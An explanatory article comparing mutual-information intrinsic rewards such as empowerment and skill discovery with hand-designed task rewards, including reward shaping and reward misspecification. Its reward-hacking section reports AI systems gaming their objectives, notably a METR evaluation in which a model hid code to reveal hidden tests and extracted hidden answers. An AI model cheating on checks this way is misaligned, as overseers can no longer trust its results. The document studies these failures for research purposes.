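# Mutual information as a task-independent reward in reinforcement learning, compared with hand-designed rewards

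## Reinforcement learning, intrinsic motivation and mutual information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal, called the reward. A designer usually writes the reward to measure progress on a task, such as points scored in a game or metres walked by a robot. Researchers have also built rewards whose formulas include no measure of task progress. Several use mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, an agent might earn reward for reaching positions from which its actions have varied and predictable effects on what it observes later.

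### States, actions and returns

A cart moves on a track of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 4. The cart's *state* is the cell it is in. At each time step, the agent observes the state and selects an *action*, left or right, and the environment returns the next state and a reward. The reward is 1 on the step that brings the cart to the dock, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. It can be deterministic ("always go right") or random ("go right with probability 0.8").

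The agent's objective is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a cart that starts in cell 1 and always goes right collects its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. If it first spends a step bumping into the left end of the track, the return drops to 0.9³ = 0.729. The discount therefore favours short routes, although the reward contains no term for speed. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, so a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10.

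Textbooks call this set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the reward function and the discount factor, and it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is well posed with any bounded reward function from states (or from states, actions and next states) to numbers, and that the theory does not specify where that function comes from. One can therefore change only the reward and keep the cart, the track and the learning algorithm. If the cart receives a reward of 1 for each arrival in cell 2 and the episode never ends, the same algorithm will train it to shuttle in and out of cell 2.

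With the dock reward, every return is zero until the cart first reaches the dock, so the agent has nothing to learn from. On four cells, random movement soon gets the cart there, but on larger problems it may never reach the goal. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the usual example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross rooms and collect keys and torches, and the score changes only when the player finds an object or reaches an exit. An agent that acts mostly at random gets no local signal of how to improve. This is one reason researchers looked for rewards that an agent could earn before making any progress on the task.

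### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The name for such rewards, "intrinsic motivation", comes from psychology. Harlow used the term in a 1950 study of rhesus monkeys, which worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other explicit reward. White argued in 1959 that exploration and play build an animal's competence, meaning its ability to deal effectively with its surroundings, and that theories based on bodily needs such as hunger and thirst could not explain them. Psychologists now distinguish activity that is interesting or enjoyable in itself from activity done for a prize, a grade or a wage.

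In machine learning, an *extrinsic reward* scores progress on a task chosen by the designer. An *intrinsic reward* is computed from the agent's own interaction with its environment, without reference to a chosen task. The dock reward is extrinsic. A reward of 1 for each cell that the cart enters for the first time would be intrinsic, because it depends only on where the cart has been. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and note that practitioners often give the agent a weighted sum of the two, λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, with λ between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm receives a single number and treats it the same way whatever its source.

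Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards do not differ in whether they originate outside or inside the agent. In software, every reward is the output of a function in some program, including both the dock reward and the reward for new cells. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper that Barto wrote with Singh and Chentanez, observes that processes in an animal's brain determine its reward signals. Even when an animal eats food from its environment, the signal that reinforces eating is produced inside the animal.

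To make this point explicit, the three redrew the standard diagram of agent and environment, and Barto used a version of the new diagram again in 2012. It splits the environment into an external part and an internal part, which is inside the organism, and all reward signals come from the internal part. In 2012 Barto also considered whether the split could at least separate rewards triggered by outside events from rewards triggered by inside ones, and concluded that it could not. Water is plainly an extrinsic reward, but how rewarding it is depends on an internal condition, since a thirsty animal finds it much more rewarding than a sated one does. Surprise, a standard example of an intrinsic reward, needs an outside event to trigger it.

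Aubret and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation by the reason for acting. One pupil does her mathematics homework because she finds it interesting, while her classmate does it for the grade. For a program, the corresponding difference is in what the reward function refers to. The dock reward refers to a cell the designer chose, while the reward for new cells refers only to the cart's own history.

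Barto doubts that there is a clean line between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, and places them on a continuum instead. He cites computational experiments in which Singh and colleagues searched through many possible reward functions, trained simulated agents on them, and scored each function by how well its agents did on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across a range of environments. Functions that also rewarded generally useful behaviour such as exploration could beat functions that rewarded only what bore directly on survival. Eating and exploring therefore both serve fitness, though exploring does so less directly. This seems right as an account of why a reward is worth having, and it matters for any claim that an intrinsic reward serves no purpose beyond itself. But the narrower distinction between formulas that name a goal and formulas that don't still holds, because one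 can check it by reading the formula, whatever purpose led someone to write it.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The quantities that follow belong to information theory, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded in order to analyse the sending of messages over noisy lines. The basic one is *entropy*, the average uncertainty of a random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

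The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a cart that is equally likely to be in any of four cells has an entropy of 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually correct. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Entropy is greatest when all values are equally likely. Much of the machine-learning literature uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats; 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

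*Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is the average of the entropy of X given each value of Y, weighted by the probability of that value.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution, Q, is from another, P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence D(P ‖ Q) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It can be read as the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. Swapping the distributions can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P is the coin that lands heads nine times in ten and Q is the fair coin, D(P ‖ Q) is 0.531 bits and D(Q ‖ P) is 0.737 bits. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P, D(P ‖ Q) is infinite.

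*Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. There are two ways to write it:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The two expressions are equal because each equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. So X gives as much information about Y, on average, as Y gives about X. Mutual information is also the divergence between the pair's joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum, and entropy can be negative, but mutual information still cannot.

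The two forms give the same number but can be interpreted differently when X is an action and Y is what the agent observes next. In the first form, mutual information is high when an observer who sees the outcome can work out which of several actions the agent took. The second form takes the variety of outcomes and subtracts the variety that remains once the action is known. A cart with a dead motor scores zero because the outcome never varies. A cart that a strong wind pushes about at random, whatever the motor does, also scores zero. Its position varies a lot, but knowing the action does not help to predict it. Estimating mutual information with the first form requires inferring the action from the outcome, while the second requires predicting the outcome from the action.

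Mutual information depends on two things, how the output responds to each input and how often each input occurs. *Channel capacity* removes the second dependence. It is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution achieves:

C = max I(X;Y), with the maximum taken over all distributions p(x)

The capacity thus depends only on the channel. A channel is any process that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, such as a telephone line or a motor.

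### An action with an unreliable effect

MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces the simplest noisy channel with a disk drive that stores each binary digit correctly with probability 1 − f and flips it with probability f. The cart would have the same fault if a bad gear drove it the wrong way with probability 0.1. If it starts in cell 2, the input X is the command, left or right, and the output Y is the cell where the cart ends up, 1 or 3.

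Let the agent choose each command half the time. The cart then lands in cell 1 or cell 3 equally often, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the command is known, the outcome still has a 0.9 to 0.1 split, and its entropy is

H(Y|X) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so a fault on one step in ten removes nearly half of the bit that a faultless gear would carry. Working backwards from the cart's position gives the same result. The command has an entropy of 1 bit, and an onlooker who sees the cart in cell 3 can be 90 per cent sure that the command was "right", which leaves 0.469 bits of doubt. The figure of 0.531 also matches the earlier divergence of the fair coin from the biased one, because mutual information equals the average divergence between the outcomes that follow a particular command and the outcomes overall.

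If the agent instead commands "right" nine times in ten, the cart lands in cell 3 with probability 0.82, H(Y) falls to 0.680 bits, and the mutual information falls to 0.211 bits. If the agent always commands "right", the mutual information is zero because the command is already certain. The even split maximizes the mutual information for this channel, so the channel capacity is 0.531 bits.

At a flip probability of 0.5, the cart's movement does not depend on the command. H(Y|X) rises to 1 bit and the mutual information is zero, however the agent chooses its commands. Above 0.5, the capacity rises again. It is back to 0.531 bits at 0.9, and reaches a full bit when the motor is wired backwards and flips every command. This is because capacity depends on how reliably the command predicts the movement, not on whether the cart moves in the commanded direction. Moving the charging dock from one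 end of the track to the other does not change the capacity either.

### Mutual information as a reward

To use mutual information as a reward, a designer must choose which two variables to relate. Three choices recur in the literature. *Empowerment* is the channel capacity, in a given state, from an agent's actions to its later observations. *Skill discovery* methods give the policy a skill label as an extra input and reward behaviour that makes the label recoverable; Yu and colleagues describe the objective as mutual information between the label and the resulting trajectory. *Information gain* relates an observation to the unknown parameters of the agent's world model.

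The three also differ in what can change their value. Empowerment in a given state depends only on how the environment responds to actions, so in a known and unchanging environment it is a fixed function of the state. The skill objective changes as the policy changes. Information gain depends on what the agent has already learned, and an observation that confirms a settled belief yields almost none. Aubret and colleagues offer the criterion that an extrinsic reward comes from a static function that ignores the agent's past experience. Empowerment is a problem for this criterion because it can fit that description, yet they count it as intrinsic. The three quantities are alike in that none of their formulas specifies a goal.

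| Variables | Usual name | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and later observations | Empowerment | Reaching states from which the choice of action makes a varied and predictable difference to what the agent observes |
| Skill label and states visited | Skill discovery | Behaving differently enough under each label that the states visited give the label away |
| Observations and model parameters | Information gain | Seeking observations that reduce the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works |

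## Hand-designed rewards: what they specify and how they fail

A reward function for the charging dock is easy to write, but most tasks take more work. The designer has to decide which events or quantities should earn reward and how much each should count, and determine whether an agent can learn from the result.

### Writing a task reward

A *sparse* reward gives a signal only on success, while a *dense* reward gives one on most steps, usually for progress. For a task with a goal state, Yu and colleagues define the sparse reward as 1 when the agent's state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise. Their dense alternative is the negative of the distance between the state and the goal. On the track, the dense reward gives the cart −3 in cell 1, −2 in cell 2 and −1 in cell 3, so the agent can learn that cell 3 is better than cell 2 before it ever reaches the dock. But the designer has to choose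 how to measure distance. Straight-line distance works on a bare track, but in a maze it can leave an agent stuck at the wall nearest the exit.

Many tasks also need a reward with several weighted terms. Yu and colleagues give the example of a standard simulated walker, whose reward function rewards staying upright and moving forward and penalizes joint effort. The weights matter as much as the terms, because if the weight on staying upright is too large, the agent may get the most reward by standing still.

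Designers mostly find such weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The researchers then observed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, as each spent an hour on a small problem called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose the reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

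All the available algorithms could learn this task from the sparse reward alone, yet 97 per cent of participants added guidance, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy did not match the best policy for the task in at least one layout of food and water. One participant assigned 1 to having neither need, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to having both needs. The agent then does best by drinking forever, because it earns 0.3 for each step at the water, and walking to the food risks steps that earn −1. Like this participant, 83 per cent ranked the states by how good each was in itself. But the algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over time, so a mildly good state that the agent can occupy indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach.

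Training an agent on a reward is a sensible way to test it, but the results can mislead. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true score during training, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). A designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm does well may therefore be fitting the reward to that algorithm's settings. The researchers acknowledge that all of this evidence comes from a single toy problem, but experts ought to make fewer mistakes on a toy problem than on harder ones.

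### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

*Reward shaping* means adding extra terms to a task reward to make learning faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

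F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to the potential of every later state. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and a final term γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the final term shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the designer makes it zero by giving the end state a potential of 0. If G is the original return and G′ the return with the bonuses, then

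G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The loss is the same on every path, so it is also the same on average when movements are random. In slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that the guarantee extends to near-optimal policies, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

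In the cart example with γ at 0.9, the best possible returns from cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the designer uses these returns as the potentials and sets the dock's potential to 0. A step right from cell 1 then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Each later step right also earns 0, including the step into the dock, where the reward of 1 cancels the potential of cell 3. A step left from cell 3 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The agent therefore finds out about each wrong move immediately, rather than after it first reaches the dock. A designer who knew these returns would not need to train an agent, but rough estimates can help too. For a grid world in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the number of grid moves to the goal, divided by 0.8.

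Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potentials. The bonuses in effect give the agent the designer's initial estimate of each state's value, which the agent then corrects through experience.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus not based on potentials can change which policy is best. In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each move gives a reward of −1, the move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1. Repeating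 this enough times gives more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions provide the same encouragement safely, because a backward move then gives −4 and the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

The example simplifies a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. An intrinsic bonus added to a task reward can cause the same problem unless it is potential-based.

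Engineers often use bonuses that the theorem does not cover. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of training a simulated humanoid robot to run, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the bonus preserves the best policy for the original reward, and that reward may not describe what the designer wanted.

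### Misspecification and reward hacking

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward as written and the outcome the designer wants. The written reward is a *proxy*, which the designer uses because it is easier to measure or optimize. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly on the written reward but fails to achieve what the designer wanted. A misspecified reward need not lead to hacking, since an agent may never discover behaviour that exploits the mismatch, or may score highly while also achieving the intended outcome.

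The best-known case comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that points would reflect finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

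DeepMind (2020) later presented the boat as a case of reward shaping that was not potential-based, with the targets as bonuses on the way to the finish, which suggests rewriting the bonuses. But according to OpenAI, the agent was rewarded only for hitting targets, not for finishing fast. If so, a potential-based bonus would have preserved the circling, because circling was already the better policy under that reward, and the designer would have had to reward finishing instead.

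We can't tell from the boat example alone how common such failures are or what makes them more likely. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a controlled study in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each setting, the researchers defined a "true" reward and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine proxies. Some proxies included the right concerns but weighted them badly, such as a traffic reward that penalized lane changes too lightly. Others measured a concern in the wrong way, such as by average speed instead of journey time, or measured it in only part of the road network. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the number of parameters in their neural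 networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell when the agents' behaviour changed suddenly, which the researchers call a phase transition. The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road and the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption to traffic. Larger networks stopped the joining car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the passengers on the slip road never reached their destinations.

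Pan and colleagues found that a designer who checked whether the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together would often have missed this problem. Among the settings where they tested the correlation, it was negative only for the motorway with the speed proxy, and hacking occurred in others where it was clearly positive. They also tried to detect hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted, less capable policy. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50.

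Their traffic experiments are stronger evidence than their *Riverraid* and insulin experiments for the general finding that a more capable agent can turn a harmless flaw into a damaging one. In *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also got higher game scores, because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints. In the insulin experiment, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's expected cost, but someone who cared only about health would have counted it as a success.

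### Automatic checks and automatic reward writing

Those agents were small networks in simulators, but by 2025 task rewards were also important in training large language models to reason. A *verifiable reward* is a task reward computed by an automatic check, such as a unit test (a short program that tests whether a piece of code works) or a comparison with a known answer to a mathematics problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that such checks avoid the cost and noise of human judgement but need problems with accessible answers, and that many give feedback only once the model has finished its solution.

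Rewarding only the final outcome of a long chain of reasoning gives sparse feedback, as the dock reward does. A *process reward model*, a learned model that scores each reasoning step, gives denser feedback, so the agent has more to learn from but also more to exploit. Liu and colleagues report that such models often help in choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear when they supply the reward during training. Outcome rewards can do better there, and process reward models may suffer severe reward hacking because their scores are noisier.

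Language models have also begun to do some of the designer's work. Yu and colleagues cite systems in which a language model writes the reward function, and others in which a model trained on images and text scores how closely the agent's surroundings match a written description of the task. This could save a lot of labour, but somebody must still describe the task correctly. Automated search may also reproduce the overfitting that Booth and colleagues measured. They observe that automated methods usually fix the reward function first and then tune everything else to suit it, and they suggest optimizing the reward function along with everything else.

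Revising a reward can also be automatic. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models trained on a learned score of human preferences. The method compares a model's answers before and after that training and fits a new reward function that would explain the difference. It then breaks this function into features and looks for those that contribute unusually much to the score of answers already identified as hacks, such as padded ones. Retraining can remove or penalize these features. The reconstructed reward had a correlation of 0.89 with the original, the method picked out hacking features with over 90 per cent precision, and the repaired models stayed within 3 per cent of their earlier capabilities. These are good results for known hacks, but they are weaker evidence that the method would find hacks nobody has yet recognized, because it starts from known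 examples.

Models can also game automatic checks, and more capable models still do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

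The estimate depends almost entirely on how those attempts are treated. METR normally marks them as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours but widens the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks lose all their data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Because METR tested a finished model, the result does not show which training reward, if any, taught the model to cheat, and METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often cheating occurs. Still, a training process that used the same tests as its reward and did not detect the cheating would have reinforced it.

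### What a task reward does well

One advantage of a task reward is that people can inspect and dispute the outcome it specifies. Anyone who reads the dock reward can see that the designer wants the cart at the dock, and can object before training starts that the cart should also avoid hitting people on the way. A traffic planner who reads "average speed" can ask about the cars on the slip road. Such questions are harder to raise when a reward has many weighted terms, but each term still refers to something in the task.

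The designer can sometimes audit the reward by calculation as well. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each participant's reward and compared its score with that of the best policy for the task. The shaping theorem requires even less computation, because a designer can tell from a bonus's formula alone whether it is safe to add. But computing the best policy is feasible only in small, known environments, and neither method can reveal a concern that the designer forgot to write down.

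A task also provides a standard of success separate from the agent's score. OpenAI could tell that its boat had failed because it never finished the course, however many points it collected. METR could identify cheating because its tasks had rules about permitted solutions, and it could then recalculate the time horizon, counting cheating attempts as failures.

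## What makes a mutual-information reward task-independent

A designer who gives the cart a new job has to write a new task reward. Supporters of mutual-information rewards claim that theirs could stay the same, because the formula includes nothing about the job. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, make this claim for empowerment, and introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. People tend to say yes even when they have no bottle to open, and without comparing their possible futures with and without the corkscrew. Salge and colleagues suggest that such judgements reflect a general preference for being prepared, and propose empowerment as a measure of preparedness.

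Salge and colleagues claim that empowerment is local, universal and task-independent. It is local because an agent can compute it from the effects of its own actions over the next few steps, without a model of the whole world. It is universal because one definition covers every agent and environment that can be described with probabilities, so an agent's empowerment remains comparable even if its body changes completely. It is task-independent because its definition refers to no specific goal or rewarded state, although Salge and colleagues allow for some minor parameters that differ between settings.

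Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest in *Keep Your Options Open* that a single measure of available options might replace utility functions that seem specific to each agent. More sugar around a bacterium gives it time to reach more places, higher rank in its group gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money in the bank gives a person more opportunities. Counting a player's available moves is already a strong rule of thumb in board games such as Othello.

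### The argument in three premises

The argument for task independence applies to mutual information in general, not only to empowerment. It has three premises:

1. Mutual information depends only on the joint probability distribution of two variables.
2. It does not change when one relabels the values of either variable, or transforms them in any way that one could undo.
3. One can compute it wherever one can describe actions and observations with probabilities.

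If these conditions hold, a reward equal to a mutual information cannot favour a state because of which state it is, and a designer can use the same formula in every environment.

The first premise follows from writing mutual information as a single sum:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The values x and y appear in the formula only inside probabilities. When the cart with the faulty gear starts in cell 2 and chooses its commands evenly, the four combinations of command and outcome have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. The mutual information is then 0.531 bits, whether the outcomes are cells, colours or bank balances. Computing the dock reward from these probabilities also requires knowing which outcome is the dock.

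For variables with separate values, the second premise takes one more step. Let f be a relabelling that gives every value of Y a different new name. The pair (x, f(y)) then has the same probability as (x, y), and f(y) has the same probability as y, so the sum contains the same terms as before. With continuous variables, a transformation can stretch or squeeze the space and thereby change the probability densities. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives a short proof that this makes no difference either. If a smooth, invertible map multiplies the density of Y at some point by a factor J, it multiplies the joint density there by J as well, and the factor cancels:

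J p(x,y) / [p(x) · J p(y)] = p(x,y) / [p(x)p(y)]

The integral over the transformed space then equals the original one by a change of variables, and the same reasoning applies to X. The entropy of a continuous variable, however, can change under such a transformation. Doubling both coordinates of a robot's position on a floor adds 2 bits to the entropy, 1 for each coordinate, but leaves the mutual information between the position and a skill label unchanged. An agent rewarded for entropy would therefore gain by spreading out over a larger area.

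Suppose a robot has eight skill labels, which it uses equally often. In one version, each label makes it hold a leg joint at a slightly different angle. In another, each label makes it walk to a different corner or doorway of a large hall. If an observer can always identify the label from the state, the uncertainty about the label falls from 3 bits to 0, so both versions earn a reward of 3 bits. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, conclude that the objective has infinitely many optima and that training will tend to find the easiest, which is why simulated robots often learn poses instead of walking. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) also attributes limited coverage of the state space to the fact that the reward doesn't depend on how far apart the states are.

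Two sets of skills can also have the same mutual information without being relabellings of each other. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of four skills in a maze. Each skill in the first set occupies one square, while each skill in the second divides its time equally between two. No two skills in the same set share a square. The entropy of the state is 2 bits for the first set and 3 bits for the second, but in the second set 1 bit of uncertainty remains once the skill's label is known. Both sets therefore have 2 bits of mutual information, although the second covers twice as much of the maze.

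The third premise is true of any world with finitely many actions and observations, but continuous quantities complicate it. If an agent could set a real number exactly and read it back without noise, the channel capacity would be infinite, because that number could carry unlimited information. Salge and colleagues point out that real systems always contain noise. If a simulation has none, its designer has to add some and decide how much.

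Empowerment still ranks states, and the middle of a maze will usually score higher than a dead end. Klyubin and colleagues write that, for a given body and environment, empowerment "systematically induces natural preferred states". The argument shows only that this ranking depends on where actions lead, not on what the states are called or what anyone wants to happen there. Aubret and colleagues cite a definition by Oudeyer and Kaplan on which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, independently of what the stimuli mean. Mutual information satisfies the second part of that definition because relabelling leaves it unchanged.

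### What the designer still chooses

The invariance covers only invertible transformations. A sensor that measures the cart's position but not the state of a nearby lamp is not invertible, because the position does not determine the lamp's state. Leaving out a variable can never raise mutual information, but the loss may be large in one state and zero in another, so the omission can change which state scores higher.

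Imagine that the cart has four commands and can be either in an open yard or stuck at a workbench. In the yard, each command moves it to a different spot, and the lamp does not respond. At the workbench, the cart cannot move, but two of the commands switch the lamp on and the other two switch it off. When every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can distinguish. Over one step, this gives the following values:

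| What the agent senses | Empowerment in the yard | Empowerment at the workbench |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Lamp only | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Position and lamp | 2 bits | 1 bit |

In the same world, the same formula gives a higher reward for being in the yard than at the workbench if the agent has the position sensor, and a lower one if it has the lamp sensor. A designer who chooses the lamp sensor has decided that the lamp matters, but not whether it should be on.

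The choice of sensor can come close to specifying a goal. If the gear on the four-cell track is reliable and the sensor detects only whether the cart is at the dock, one-step empowerment is 1 bit in cell 3, where the cart can enter the dock or turn away, and 0 in cells 1 and 2. An agent that maximizes empowerment would head towards the dock but then shuttle between cells 2 and 3, because entering the dock ends the episode and with it the reward.

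Salge and colleagues describe a grid-world experiment in which empowerment depends on the agent's actions as well as its sensors. A box stands in the centre, and the agent can move in four directions or stay put, with a horizon of five steps. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, every position has the same empowerment. If it can also sense the box, positions near the box score higher, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. If the box is immovable, it blocks the way, and positions near it score lower whether or not the agent senses it. Salge and colleagues consider this sensitivity useful, and suggest that a designer could make an agent concentrate on changing its location by computing empowerment for a location sensor alone. Choosing the sensor this way is sensible engineering, but it also specifies part of a task.

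The *horizon*, the number of steps over which actions count, can also change the ranking. Over one step, a small room with walls just out of reach scores the same as an open field. In a 10-by-10 maze, Salge and colleagues show five-step values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to about 11 and 46 reachable squares. Over 100 steps, the agent could reach every square from every other, so each would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent senses every action it has taken, because each sequence of actions then produces a different observation. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent needs some limits on its power and perception for empowerment to guide it, and they leave the choice of those limits as an open question.

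The resolution of a measurement can by itself make an agent prefer some states to others. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach a reading of 1 or 2, but from 1.0 either move gives a reading of 1. It therefore appears to have more influence at 1.5, although the line is uniform. This difference is genuine if the agent's senses are that coarse, but an artefact if the designer rounded only to simplify the computation.

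In skill discovery, the number of labels limits the reward. Eight equally likely labels allow at most 3 bits, and sixteen allow 4. The type of label also matters. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) reports that using sets of proportions that add up to 1 as labels is a good compromise, since they are more expressive than a short list of separate labels but still easy enough to identify from behaviour.

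Designers also decide which features of the state to give the *discriminator*, the learned model that predicts the label. Some give it only a robot's horizontal coordinates, so that skills must differ in location. Park and colleagues object that somebody has to choose those coordinates by hand and that the robot then neglects behaviour other than locomotion. According to *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), even algebraically equivalent forms of the objective can produce different skills, because algorithms differ in how they approximate entropy, represent trajectories and encode skills.

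Some methods give up the invariance of mutual information and reward the distance between the states that different skills reach, so the designer must define distance. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) observes that this choice governs the behaviour: straight-line distance encourages the agent to visit states that are far apart, while a distance that is larger for less probable transitions encourages it to make rare ones. A designer who wants to reward walking across a hall more than moving a joint slightly must make some such judgement about which differences matter.

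### A reward that depends on the agent's behaviour

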